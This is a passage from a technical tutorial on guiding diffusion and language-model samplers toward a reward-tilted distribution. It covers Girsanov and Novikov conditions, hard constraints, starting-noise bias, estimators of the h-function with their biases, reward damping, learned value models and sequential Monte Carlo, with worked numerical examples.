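$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{1}{2}\int_0^T g^2\, \lVert \nabla \log h \rVert^2\, ds\right)\right] < \infty,$$

where the average is over the base process. If it holds, $L$ averages 1 and Girsanov's theorem applies. Guidance with a fixed upper bound always satisfies it when the total noise $\int g^2 ds$ is finite.

Novikov's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Let the base process be Brownian motion from 0 over one unit of time, so its output is a standard Gaussian, and let the reward be $x^2$ with $\beta = 2.1$. Then $Z$ is 4.58 and the added drift is $y/(s + 0.05)$. Solving the corrected equation gives a Gaussian output with variance 21, as the target requires. But the expectation in Novikov's condition is infinite here, and for every $\beta$ between 2 and about 2.196. Krylov's *A simple proof of a result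 of A. Novikov* proves the same conclusion under a weaker condition and gives another case where Novikov's condition fails but $L$ still has mean 1.

Blanchet and Ruf (2012) explain why such cases are harmless in *A Weak Convergence Criterion Constructing Changes of Measure*. If the new distribution over paths exists, the ratio of new to old probabilities is automatically a martingale. Tilting defines the new distribution from the start by giving each base path the weight $w/Z$, so a finite, positive $Z$ is enough to keep the average of $L$ at 1 for the exact $h$. Novikov's condition is more useful for a learned correction, because an estimate of $h$ is generally not a martingale, so this argument does not cover it.

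### Hard constraints

Under a hard constraint, $h$ is the probability that the output lands in the permitted set $A$. At the final time, $h$ is 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside, so it no longer has a positive lower bound. Suppose the base process is again Brownian motion from 0 over one unit of time, and the output must be positive. At position $x$ with time $\tau$ left, $h = \Phi(x/\sqrt{\tau})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The table gives the guidance at three positions.

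| Time left | At $x = -0.3$ | At $x = 0$ | At $x = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 32.8 | 7.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 3,003 | 79.8 | 0.00 |

On the forbidden side, the drift approaches the distance to the boundary divided by the time left, which is just fast enough to bring the path across before the end. The drift has no upper limit.

*Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) handles this by stopping the argument at time $T - \varepsilon$. If the sampler's noise stays above some positive level, $h$ is smooth and positive until then, and Girsanov's theorem gives the usual drift. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ doesn't change the distribution of the earlier part of the path, so the results for all $\varepsilon$ define one distribution over the path before $T$. Along base paths, $h/p(A)$ converges to $1/p(A)$ if the path ends in $A$ and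 to 0 otherwise. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero then shows that the endpoint follows the base distribution restricted to $A$.

The proof relies on Novikov's condition up to time $T - \varepsilon$, which can fail when outputs are unbounded. In the example above, the expectation in that condition is infinite once less than about 30% of the time remains. The conclusion still holds because $h/p(A)$ never exceeds $1/p(A)$, so $L$ is bounded and its mean cannot decrease.

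A practical sampler also stops early, or takes a last step that only approximates the exact process. With 1% of the time left, 3.2% of the exactly corrected paths in the example are still on the forbidden side. Developers who need every output to satisfy the constraint should therefore also test the finished outputs.

Rare constraints also magnify errors in the base model. Guo and colleagues show that conditioning can multiply the total variation distance between the base model and the data by at most $3/(2p(A))$. If $p(A)$ is 0.01, an error of 0.001 could become 0.15. Their Wasserstein bound has no explicit factor of $1/p(A)$, and they describe it as stable for rare events. However, it assumes that the average of $h^{-3/2}$ along the corrected paths is at most a constant. That average is at least $p(A)^{-3/2}$, which is 1,000 when $p(A)$ is 0.01, so the constant must be larger for rarer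 events.

Jaiswal and Farooque describe $h$ for a hard constraint through a differential equation. In noise time it reads

$$\partial_t h = \tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \Delta h + \left(g^2\, \nabla \log p_t - f x\right) \cdot \nabla h, \qquad h_0 = \mathbf{1}_A.$$

The first term on the right spreads $h$ out as heat spreads through a metal bar, and the second carries it along. The paper proves that $h$ is the only bounded solution. Along a sampling path, a bounded solution is a martingale, so it must equal its expected final value, which is $h$. Boundedness is needed because heat equations can have other solutions that start from the same values and grow extremely fast.

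The starting values also need care because, at the edge of the permitted set in the example, $h$ is $1/2$ at every positive noise level and so approaches neither 0 nor 1. The output has zero probability of landing exactly on the edge, so Jaiswal and Farooque require only that $h_t(X_t)$ converge to the correct value along almost every path.

Constraints that fix the output exactly cause a stronger blow-up. Qi, He and Liu (2026), in *SDDBMs*, show that a linear drift with bounded coefficients always leaves some randomness at the end of a finite run. Reaching a fixed endpoint with such a drift therefore requires unbounded coefficients, like the $1/\tau$ in the Brownian drift $(z-x)/\tau$. They replace the exact endpoint with a narrow Gaussian. If its standard deviation is $\delta$, the drift for Brownian motion becomes

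$$\frac{z - x}{\tau + \delta^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the coefficient never exceeds 100. The Gaussian weights the base distribution, so for a path from 0 over unit time the output has mean $0.99z$ rather than $z$. Qi and colleagues correct for this by shifting and widening the Gaussian.

### The starting noise

The corrected sampler should start from $p_T(x)\,h_T(x)/Z$. If it starts from the base noise $p_T$ instead, its output has density

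$$p(x)\, w(x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{h_T(X_T)} \,\Big|\, X_0 = x\right],$$

because each starting point has its own normalising constant. If the output is independent of the starting noise, $h_T = Z$ everywhere and this is the target. If the starting noise fully determines the output, $h_T$ equals the output's weight and cancels it, which leaves the base distribution.

Most cases lie in between. In the Gaussian example with base mean 0, base variance 1, reward $-(x-2)^2$ and $\beta = 1$, suppose the starting noise determines a given share of the output's variance.

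| Share determined by the start | Output mean | Output variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 1.329 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.708 |
| 1 (base) | 0 | 1 |

*Adjoint Matching* (2024) calls this error the initial value function bias. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that with a Gaussian base and this kind of reward, any remaining dependence on the start makes the mean move too little and leaves the variance too large along every axis.

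The oldest remedy is to run the noising process for longer. Chang and colleagues use a process with $\alpha_T = e^{-T}$, leave the starting noise untilted, and allow for an initialisation error of order $d\,e^{-T}$ in $d$ dimensions. In the Gaussian example, the share determined by the starting noise is $e^{-2T}$, which is 0.14 at $T = 1$ and 0.0025 at $T = 3$.

Rare constraints need longer noising. For a constraint with probability $p(A)$, Jaiswal and Farooque bound the total variation error from an untilted start by

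$$\frac{1}{2p(A)}\sqrt{\frac{I(X_0; X_T)}{2}},$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much the noised output reveals about the clean one. If $\alpha_T^2$ is $10^{-6}$ and the squared length of an output averages 1,000, the bound is 1.6% for $p(A) = 0.5$ but 79% for $p(A) = 0.01$. The true error may be far smaller, because only information about the constraint matters and $I$ counts everything. The error also can't grow during sampling, since running the same random process from two starting distributions never increases the total variation distance between them.

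Long noising helps only if the sampler reverses the noising process with its full amount of noise. Samplers with less noise have the same distribution at each time but a stronger link between start and output. This matters for the many recent image models that blend data and noise linearly, with $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, and sample with little noise or none. For these, *Adjoint Matching* prescribes a memoryless noise schedule, which makes the output independent of the start. Mammadov and colleagues give the formula, which in noise time is

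$$g(t)^2 = \frac{2t}{1-t}.$$

In the Gaussian case, Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no other schedule in this family gives the exact tilt from an untilted start. But this schedule's noise is infinite at $t = 1$, where sampling begins. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that in practice developers have to limit the noise there and take smaller steps.

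Skipping the worst part, near $t = 1$, often has little effect on the output. If the sampler starts at $t = 0.95$ and the base variance is 1, the starting point determines only 0.3% of the output's variance. Along an axis with variance 100, however, the share is 22%, so the sampler needs to start closer to $t = 1$ when the data vary widely in some directions.

The third remedy is to draw the starting noise from its tilted distribution. Guo, Tang and Xu include this distribution in their theorem, although their algorithms start from ordinary noise. A developer with a good estimate of $h_T$ can draw starting points by rejection sampling. Each attempt takes one evaluation of $h_T$ rather than a whole generated output, so even many rejections may be practical. Lu describes an alternative in which a particle method starts from ordinary noise and gives each particle an initial weight of $h_T$.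 Both options work however strongly the output depends on the starting noise, but they require accurate values of $h_T$, whereas the other two remedies require only the gradient of $h$ at later steps.

### Deterministic generators

A deterministic sampler has only one possible next state. Multiplying that state's probability by $h(\text{next})/h(\text{current})$ and normalising leaves it at 1, so the correction has no effect. *h-Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument in continuous time, that when $g = 0$, the next-step distribution is a single point and the transform is undefined.

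If the sampler maps starting noise $x$ to the output $F(x)$, we can still sample from the target by drawing $x$ from the tilted density proportional to $p_T(x)\,w(F(x))$. This moves the whole sampling problem into the space of starting noise, where finding points with large weights may be just as hard.

The other valid method defines $h$ through a stochastic process with the same distribution at each time, and then converts the corrected process back to a deterministic one:

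$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f x - \tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \left(\nabla \log p_t + \nabla \log h_t\right).$$

Here $g$ is the noise of the stochastic process, even though the final sampler adds none. *h-Flow* uses this construction to edit images with linear-blend models, and its choice of $g$ is the memoryless schedule. The infinite noise then causes no trouble. Substituting the formula for guidance as a difference between two best guesses gives

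$$\tfrac{1}{2} g^2\, \nabla \log h_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}^*[X_0 \mid X_t = x] - \mathbb{E}[X_0 \mid X_t = x]}{t},$$

which at $t = 1$ is simply the target mean minus the base mean.

Replacing $h_t(x)$ with the weight of the output that the deterministic sampler would produce from $x$ gives the wrong distribution. For example, take a standard Gaussian base with $f = -1$ and $g^2 = 2$, for which the uncorrected deterministic sampler leaves every point where it is. With the reward $-(x-2)^2$ and $\beta = 1$, this shortcut multiplies each point's distance from 2 by $e^{-2T}$. At $T = 5$ every sample ends almost exactly at 2, whereas the target has mean 1.333 and variance 0.333. Averaging over possible outputs, as $h_t$ does, preserves the spread.

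### Checking the conditions

| Condition | What it guarantees | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| $Z$ is finite and positive | The target exists, and $L$ averages 1 for the exact $h$ | Bound the reward, or compare its upper tail with $e^{-s/\beta}$ |
| Weights have an upper bound and outputs lie in a bounded region | $h_t$ has bounded derivatives at every positive noise level | Use the known ranges of rewards and outputs, or clip the reward |
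| Weights have a positive lower bound | $h_t$ stays away from zero, and $K$ limits how far errors grow | Compute $K = e^{R/\beta}$ from the reward range $R$ |
| Novikov's condition | Girsanov's theorem applies, including to a learned correction | Find an upper bound on the guidance over the whole run |
| Hard constraint with $p(A) > 0$ | The correction is valid at every time before the end, and its limit satisfies the constraint | Estimate $p(A)$ from base samples, and test every finished output |
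| The start is tilted, or independent of the output | The final distribution has no initial bias | Generate several base outputs from each of several starting points; if the start is untilted, the average weights should agree |
| The sampler adds noise | The transform can change the odds at each step | Inspect the noise schedule; if it is zero, use the deterministic equation with $h$ from a stochastic process |

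## Estimating the correction and the errors that estimates cause

The h-function averages the weight over every completion the base model might produce, so most samplers have to estimate it. The estimates that need the least compute replace the average with a single evaluation of the reward. Those that need more simulate completions or train a network. An error in the estimate changes the distribution the sampler reaches, often in a predictable direction.

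### Scoring the predicted clean output

At every step, a diffusion model's score gives a best guess of the clean output, $m_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[X_0 \mid X_t = x]$. Diffusion posterior sampling, which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023 for problems such as image restoration, evaluates the weight at this guess:

$$h_t(x) \approx w(m_t(x)), \qquad \nabla \log h_t(x) \approx \frac{1}{\beta} \nabla\, r(m_t(x)).$$

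The sampler differentiates through both the reward function and the denoising network, so the reward must have a usable gradient. Zhu and colleagues point out that such methods move the expectation inside the weight function, so they compute the weight of the average predicted output instead of averaging the weight over possible outputs. This is harmless when little uncertainty about the output remains, but early in sampling the average can be unlike any real output.

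The example with data at $-1$ and $+1$ shows the effect. The rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The best guess lies between the two points, so we have to extend the reward to that region. We use the straight line $(1+x)/2$. The table gives both versions of the guidance in multiples of $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$.

| Best guess | Exact guidance | Guidance from the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.9$ | 0.46 | 0.19 |
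| 0 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The shortcut's push towards the high-reward point is less than half the correct size near the low-reward point and more than twice the correct size near the high-reward point. If we extended the reward with a step instead of a line, the shortcut would give no push.

### Using the mean reward

Another shortcut replaces $\log h$ with the mean reward of the completions, divided by $\beta$. The two are related by

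$$\log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid x] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]}{\beta} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)}{2\beta^2} + \cdots$$

After token *b* in the two-token tree, at $\beta = 0.5$, the first term is 2.20 and the second is 0.18, while the true value is 2.49. Keeping only the first term gave the earlier estimate of 9.03 instead of 12.11. A sampler that makes this error at the first token and then uses the correct weights gives the three answers probabilities of 0.499, 0.275 and 0.226, instead of the target 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. The error grows quickly as the tilt gets stronger. At $\beta = 0.25$, keeping only the first term gives 81 instead of 347.

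A diffusion sampler uses only the gradient, so leaving out the variance causes no error if the variance is the same at every $x$. For a linear reward and a Gaussian base, the variance is constant and leaving it out gives the exact gradient. For a reward that falls with squared distance from an optimum, the variance rises away from the optimum, so leaving it out makes the pull toward the optimum too strong.

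### Guidance scales above one

Classifier guidance gets $\nabla \log h$ from a classifier, and classifier-free guidance gets it from a single diffusion network that works both with and without a label $y$. By Bayes' rule, the difference between its two scores is $\nabla \log p_t(y \mid x)$, so the sampler can use

$$s(x) + c\,[\,s(x, y) - s(x)\,],$$

where $s$ is the learned score and $c$ is the guidance scale. With perfect networks, $c = 1$ samples the correct conditional distribution. As explained earlier, a scale above 1 doesn't sample the tilt by $w^c$.

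The size of the error is easy to calculate for a standard Gaussian base with reward $-(x-2)^2$ and $\beta = 1$, if the noising process is long enough for the start to be independent of the output.

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt, $\beta = 1$ | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| Exact tilt, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.600 | 0.200 |
| Guidance doubled, stochastic sampler | 1.778 | 0.160 |
| Guidance doubled, deterministic sampler | 1.957 | 0.111 |

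Doubling the guidance moves the mean too far and shrinks the variance too much. The outcome also depends on whether the sampler adds noise. Guo and colleagues cite a result that diversity falls as the guidance scale rises, and warn that very large scales make the outputs collapse onto a few modes.

### Simulating a few completions

The plug-in estimate simulates $k$ completions from the current point and averages their weights:

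$$\hat h_t(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w\big(X_0^{(i)}\big).$$

The estimate's average is exactly $h_t(x)$, but samplers use ratios or logarithms of the estimate, which are biased. In the tree, suppose the sampler estimates $h(b)$ from simulated completions before choosing the first token. The correct probability of *b* is 0.574, but the probability the sampler assigns to it averages 0.49 with one completion and 0.556 with ten, because small batches often miss the high-reward third answer.

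For diffusion models, the usual plug-in method differentiates $\log \hat h_t$ through each simulated completion, with its random numbers held fixed. With one completion ($k = 1$), the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves $\nabla r(X_0)/\beta$. For smooth rewards, the expected value of this term is the gradient of the mean reward divided by $\beta$. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for a Gaussian base, the random errors at separate steps cancel as the steps get smaller, leaving only the bias.

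They then calculate the effect of this bias for a Gaussian base with variance $v$ and reward $-(x-a)^2$. The mean reward of the completions is $-(m_t(x)-a)^2 - v_t$, where $v_t$ is their variance and doesn't depend on $x$. The guidance is therefore the same on average whether it is computed from the best guess, the mean reward or one simulated completion. All three divide by $\beta$, while the exact formula divides by $\beta + 2v_t$.

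With $\kappa = v/\beta$, the deterministic sampler moves the mean a fraction

$$\sqrt{\pi\kappa}\; e^{-\kappa}\, \mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt{\kappa}), \qquad \mathrm{erfi}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^z e^{u^2}\,du,$$

of the way to the optimum, and multiplies the variance by $e^{-2\kappa}$. The exact tilt has $2\kappa/(1+2\kappa)$ and $1/(1+2\kappa)$ instead. At $\kappa = 1$ the pull is 1.08 where it should be 0.67, and the variance factor is 0.135 where it should be 0.333. The mean passes the optimum whenever $\kappa$ is above about 0.85, and the overshoot is largest, at 28%, near $\kappa = 2.3$.

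Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse the deterministic sampler. A similar calculation for the fully stochastic sampler gives a pull of $1 - e^{-2\kappa}$ and a variance factor of $(1 - e^{-4\kappa})/(4\kappa)$. The table compares the two samplers for $v = 1$, a base mean of 0 and $a = 2$.

| $\beta$ | Exact mean, variance | One completion, deterministic | One completion, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
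| 4 | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.849, 0.607 | 0.787, 0.632 |
| 1 | 1.333, 0.333 | 2.152, 0.135 | 1.729, 0.245 |
| 0.1 | 1.905, 0.048 | 2.121, $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2.000, 0.025 |

The stochastic sampler has a smaller error because its fresh noise and the base score partly restore the spread, but both samplers still over-optimise. At $\beta = 1$ the deterministic sampler has a mean reward of $-0.16$, compared with $-0.78$ for the target, even though its average output lies beyond the optimum. The estimate alone causes this over-optimisation, not a flaw in the reward function.

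Simulating more completions improves the estimate only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that going from one completion to $k$ moves the output distribution by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$ in $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, the largest distance that any probability mass has to travel. This is because reweighting can only favour completions already in the batch, and the most extreme of $k$ Gaussian draws is on average at most $\sqrt{2 \log k}$ standard deviations from the mean. If the tilt should shift the mean completion by $D$ standard deviations, the estimate therefore needs at least $e^{D^2/2}$ completions, which is about 90 for $D = 3$ and about 270,000 for $D = 5$. The limit doesn't matter when the shift is well below one standard deviation.

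### Reward damping

In the Gaussian case, the remedy is to put the missing term back. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the fixed temperature with

$$\beta_t = \beta + 2v_t, \qquad v_t = \frac{v\,\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t^2 v + \sigma_t^2}.$$

Reward damping uses a schedule for the temperature $1/\beta_t$ to keep the guidance weak while the output is uncertain and bring it to full strength once the output is settled. For $v = \beta = 1$, the temperature falls from 3 at pure noise to 2 at the halfway point $\alpha_t = \sigma_t$, and to 1 at the end. If the base variance is the same in every direction and the reward is $-\lVert x - a \rVert^2$, damped guidance with one completion is exact and requires no extra computation.

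A higher constant temperature can't have the same effect. If we raise it until the deterministic sampler has the correct variance of 0.333, the mean is 1.54 instead of 1.33.

For images, $v$ is unknown and differs between directions, so Dandapanthula and Boffi tune $\sqrt{v}$ as a hyperparameter. The factor 2 in the schedule comes from the curvature of their reward. For a linear reward with a Gaussian base, undamped guidance is exact, and damping would make it too weak.

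Tests of damping used FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right of the image, minus the brightness elsewhere. Undamped guidance increased this reward by removing the welder described in the prompt, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, undamped guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance kept the fur orange and turned the fox's sweater and the background blue. With ImageReward, a model of human preferences, undamped guidance dropped the prompt's split scene of a miner above and below ground, and damped guidance preserved the split.

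These comparisons rest on four images per setting, judged by eye. Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that damping with one completion matches or beats eight completions without it. However, the damped runs used a nominal $1/\beta$ of 100 and the eight-completion runs used 50, so the comparison changes two things at once. Using one completion is clearly faster, taking 11–23 seconds per image compared with 37–76 for eight.

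The Gaussian theory doesn't explain all of these failures. Brightness and blueness are linear in the pixel values, and the theory predicts no overshoot for linear rewards. Those failures must have another cause, perhaps the non-Gaussian distribution of images or the rescaling of every guidance gradient to unit length.

### Choosing between separated modes

Damping corrects the pull within one mode, but a sampler may also need to move probability from one mode to another. Dandapanthula and Boffi study a base distribution with equal Gaussian modes at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, and a reward of $-R$ for negative outputs and 0 for the others. The exact tilt gives non-negative outputs a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-R/\beta})$. Plug-in guidance leaves this probability at $1/2$ for every finite $k$, because the reward is flat on both sides of its step, so every simulated gradient is zero.

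Running the sampler $n$ times and keeping the best output succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, since it fails only if all $n$ outputs are negative. With $n = 4$ this is 0.938, and an experiment gave 0.931. But best-of-n doesn't reproduce the tilt. If $R/\beta = 2$, the target probability is 0.881. Three runs come close, at 0.875, but more runs move the result further from the target.

The complete failure depends on the step in the reward. For smooth rewards, Dandapanthula and Boffi give a less formal argument that completions usually stay in the mode nearest the current point, so a distant mode has little influence however high its reward. In their test with a smooth reward, plug-in guidance shifted outputs towards the better mode. In the example with data at $-1$ and $+1$, the gradient of the mean reward near the wrong point was 0.19, while the exact guidance was 0.46, which suggests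 why the shift can be too small.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested a base model that samples uniformly from 18 squares of a checkerboard, with a smooth reward centred on one point and $\beta = 0.1$. Rejection sampling provided exact samples. They report the mean reward and the total variance, summed over the two coordinates.

| Method | Mean reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
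| One completion | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight completions | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| One completion, best of 2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| One completion, best of 4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Damped, best of 4 | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Here guidance alone leaves too many samples far from the reward's centre, which is the opposite of its error within a single mode. Best-of-2 and damped best-of-4 both come close to the target, but undamped best-of-4 overshoots it. So $n$ and the damping need tuning, and most applications have no exact samples to tune them against.

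The same pattern appeared with FLUX.1-dev on a prompt for a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward came from a vision-language model's answer to whether the image clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". The table gives the mean probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
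| One completion | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight completions | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| One completion, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Undamped guidance with one completion lowered the reward. With 16 images to choose from, the four methods differ by less than the uncertainty, and most of the improvement comes from selection.

### Guidance without reward gradients

Plug-in guidance misses the step because it differentiates the reward. DOIT, a method that Zhu and colleagues published in February 2026, differentiates the sampler's next move instead. If $\phi(y \mid x)$ is the Gaussian density of moving from $x$ to the next point $y$, then

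$$\nabla h(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(X_0)\, \nabla_x \log \phi(y \mid x)\,\right],$$

where the average is over complete continuations from $x$. The gradient of $\log \phi$ is essentially the random shock of the next step, divided by its size. DOIT simulates $M$ continuations and measures which shocks tend to precede high weights. The reward can be a step function or a program that returns only a number, such as the software that scores candidate molecules.

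To get $\nabla \log h$, the sampler divides this estimate by the average weight, or by a small floor if the average is lower. With a single continuation whose weight is above the floor, the weight cancels and leaves only the random shock, which averages zero. DOIT therefore guides too little when it uses too few simulations. Differentiating the reward through one completion can instead guide too much.

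The estimates are also noisy when steps are short. For example, suppose Brownian motion starts at 0, runs for one unit of time in 100 steps, and must end above 0. The exact guidance at the start is 0.80, but an estimate from 100 continuations has a standard error of about 1.4. Much of this noise averages out over the 100 steps, but when a constraint is very rarely satisfied, few continuations succeed, so there are few to average.

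Zhu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the guidance falls like $M^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms, where $M$ is the number of simulations. The proof assumes that the base model satisfies the target condition with probability at least $\rho$ and that its score changes smoothly. The exponent does not depend on the dimension. The resulting bound on the total variation distance from the target has three parts: the base model's own error multiplied by about $1/\rho$, the error from finite steps, and a simulation error that falls like $M^{-1/12}$. Halving the simulation error in this bound takes about 4,000 times as many simulations. The guarantee shows that the method converges, but it is too weak to help a developer choose $M$.

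It also covers a slower algorithm than the one used in most of the experiments. To save time, the practical version simulates only the next step and then uses a predicted clean output, as the first shortcut does. It also multiplies the correction by an adjustable strength. With Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image model, and a strength of 6, it raised the mean aesthetic score from 6.37 to 6.73 in 1.7 seconds per image. Full simulation reached 6.71 in 39.6 seconds.

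On nine simulated locomotion tasks from the D4RL benchmark, DOIT averaged 87.6 points, compared with 86.1 for the best competing method that needs no training. These results show that the practical version raises rewards, but not whether its outputs follow the tilted distribution.

### Learning h by regression

Simulation has to be repeated for every output, whereas a trained network can be reused. The simplest training method draws clean outputs $X_0$ from the base model, adds noise, and fits a function $h_\theta$ to their weights by minimising

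$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta(X_t) - w(X_0)\right)^2\right].$$

This loss equals the mean squared distance from $h_\theta$ to $h_t$ plus a constant, so the exact $h_t$ minimises it. Guo and colleagues use the same loss for hard constraints, along the base sampler's paths. They call it the martingale loss because $h$ is a martingale along those paths.

A good fit to $h$ doesn't guarantee good guidance. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\sin(nx)/n$ on $[0, 2\pi]$. As $n$ grows, it approaches zero, but its derivative $\cos(nx)$ still oscillates between $-1$ and 1. If $h_\theta$ differs from $h$ by this function with $n = 100$, its values are wrong by at most 0.01, but its gradient is wrong by up to 1.

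Their remedy, Doob's matching, adds a penalty $\eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla h_\theta(X_t) \rVert^2$ to the loss. A ripple $\sin(nx)/n$ on its own costs about $\eta/2$ however small it is, so training has a reason to remove it. The penalty also flattens the true slopes of $h$, so $\eta$ has to shrink as the number of samples $N$ grows. For weights with positive upper and lower bounds and outputs in a bounded region of dimension $d$, Chang and colleagues prove that

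$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla \log h_\theta - \nabla \log h_t \rVert^2 \le C\, \sigma_t^{-8}\, N^{-1/(d+4)}.$$

According to this bound, halving the squared error takes $2^{d+4}$ times as many samples, which is 64 times for $d = 2$ and about 16,000 times for $d = 10$. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the bound is not useful for them unless $h$ has a simpler structure that a network can exploit. The factor $\sigma_t^{-8}$ also makes the bound 256 times larger whenever the noise level halves.

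Guo and colleagues propose a different remedy, the martingale-covariation loss. After learning $h_\theta$, they train a second network $q$ to predict its gradient from short steps of the base sampler. For a step of length $\delta$ from $Y_s$ to $Y_{s+\delta}$, the regression target is

$$\frac{\left(h_\theta(Y_{s+\delta}) - h_\theta(Y_s)\right)\left(Y_{s+\delta} - Y_s\right)}{g^2 \delta}.$$

The sampler then uses $q/h_\theta$ as its guidance. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the average of this target approaches $\nabla h_\theta$, including any ripples, so the second network doesn't remove the original problem in that limit. But with finite steps, the target averages over the step's noise, which blurs short ripples. For noise of size 0.1, the blur reduces the slope of $\sin(nx)/n$ by 39% at $n = 10$ and removes it almost entirely at $n = 100$.

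Their convergence rates have the same gap. If both networks can represent their targets and training behaves well, the errors fall as one over the square root of the number of training steps, with no explicit dependence on dimension. But the total error also includes the difference between the covariation of $h_\theta$ and that of the true $h$, which they do not bound. The effect of dimension may be hidden in that term and in the assumptions about the networks.

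The second network helped in small tests. For a two-dimensional Gaussian with both coordinates restricted to values above 1, the Wasserstein distance from the target was 0.345 with the martingale loss alone and 0.077 with the covariation loss. In a one-dimensional test, the samples from both methods were easily distinguishable from the target by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, although those from the covariation loss were again closer.

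A learned correction can fall far short of its target. Guo and colleagues generated returns for four US stocks, conditioned on Tesla's cumulative log return over the last ten days being below $-5\%$. For an equally weighted portfolio, base-model outputs that met this condition had a mean five-day return of $-2.21\%$. With a guidance scale of 1, as the theory prescribes, the martingale loss gave a mean of $-0.01\%$ and the covariation loss $-0.36\%$. Raising the scale to 5 improved the martingale version's mean to $-1.34\%$ but overstated the risk of large losses, with the worst 5% of outcomes beginning at $-9.4\%$ instead of $-8.7\%$.

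### Value models built from reward models

For images, a model that learns to estimate the correction also has to recognize the content that the reward function scores. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) avoids training such a model from scratch by connecting the early layers of a diffusion model, which can process noisy images, to the later layers of an existing reward model. A linear fit identifies the layers that match best, and a short training run adjusts the connection. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 × 512 resolution, the procedure takes about 10 hours on one GPU.

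The resulting model keeps much of the reward model's accuracy. A version of the preference model HPSv3 matched human choices 84.5% of the time at noise level 0.5 and 75.7% at noise level 0.9, compared with 85.5% for the original on clean images.

The next table shows the results of replacing the predicted clean output in diffusion posterior sampling with this model. ImageReward was not the reward being optimised, so it gives a partial check on quality.

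| Optimised reward | Guidance | Optimised score | ImageReward | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (match to prompt) | None | 28.86 | 0.95 | – |
| | Predicted clean output | 33.01 | 0.50 | 52.2 |
| | Stitched model | 33.12 | 0.68 | 14.6 |
| Aesthetic score | None | 5.31 | 0.95 | – |
| | Predicted clean output | 5.73 | 0.82 | 54.2 |
| | Stitched model | 5.87 | 0.98 | 14.7 |

The stitched model is faster because the sampler no longer has to differentiate through the full denoiser and the image decoder. It also lowers the ImageReward score less, but the drop is still large when CLIP is the target.

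One likely reason is that *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* trains the network to predict the mean reward, which made training more stable than predicting the soft value. This avoids the error of scoring a blurred guess but not the error of ignoring the variance. In the Gaussian example the two errors have the same effect, so even a perfectly trained network of this kind would make the correction too strong.

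## Reweighting many partial samples with sequential Monte Carlo

When a stepwise sampler relies on an estimate $\hat h$ of the h-function, errors in $\hat h$ bias its samples, and no later step corrects them. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and uses $\hat h$ only to decide which to continue. It then corrects for those decisions using the true weight of each finished output. With enough particles, the output distribution approaches the target even if $\hat h$ is poor.

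### The algorithm

For text, $N$ particles start from the same prompt, and we set $\hat h = 1$ for the empty text. At each step, the sampler

1. extends every particle by one token drawn from the base model;
2. gives each particle the incremental weight $G_t = \hat h(x_{1:t})/\hat h(x_{1:t-1})$;
3. resamples, which means drawing $N$ particles with replacement in proportion to these weights.

Resampling copies promising particles and drops poor ones. At the last step, the true weight $w(x)$ replaces $\hat h(x_{1:T})$, and the sampler returns one particle, chosen with probability proportional to its final incremental weight. For any text, the product of the incremental weights is $w(x)$, because the intermediate estimates cancel as they do in the exact stepwise sampler.

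On the two-token tree at $\beta = 0.5$, sequential Monte Carlo with four particles and the exact $h$ returns the three answers with probabilities 0.727, 0.202 and 0.071. The target probabilities are 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, and importance resampling with four complete draws gave 0.739, 0.225 and 0.036. The third answer appears about twice as often as it did with importance resampling, because copies of *b* give it more chances. But 66% of the time none of the four particles starts with *b*, and resampling can't create one.

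### An unbiased estimate of Z from biased samples

Multiplying the average incremental weights of all the steps gives an estimate of the normalising constant:

$$\hat Z = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bar G_t, \qquad \bar G_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_t^i.$$

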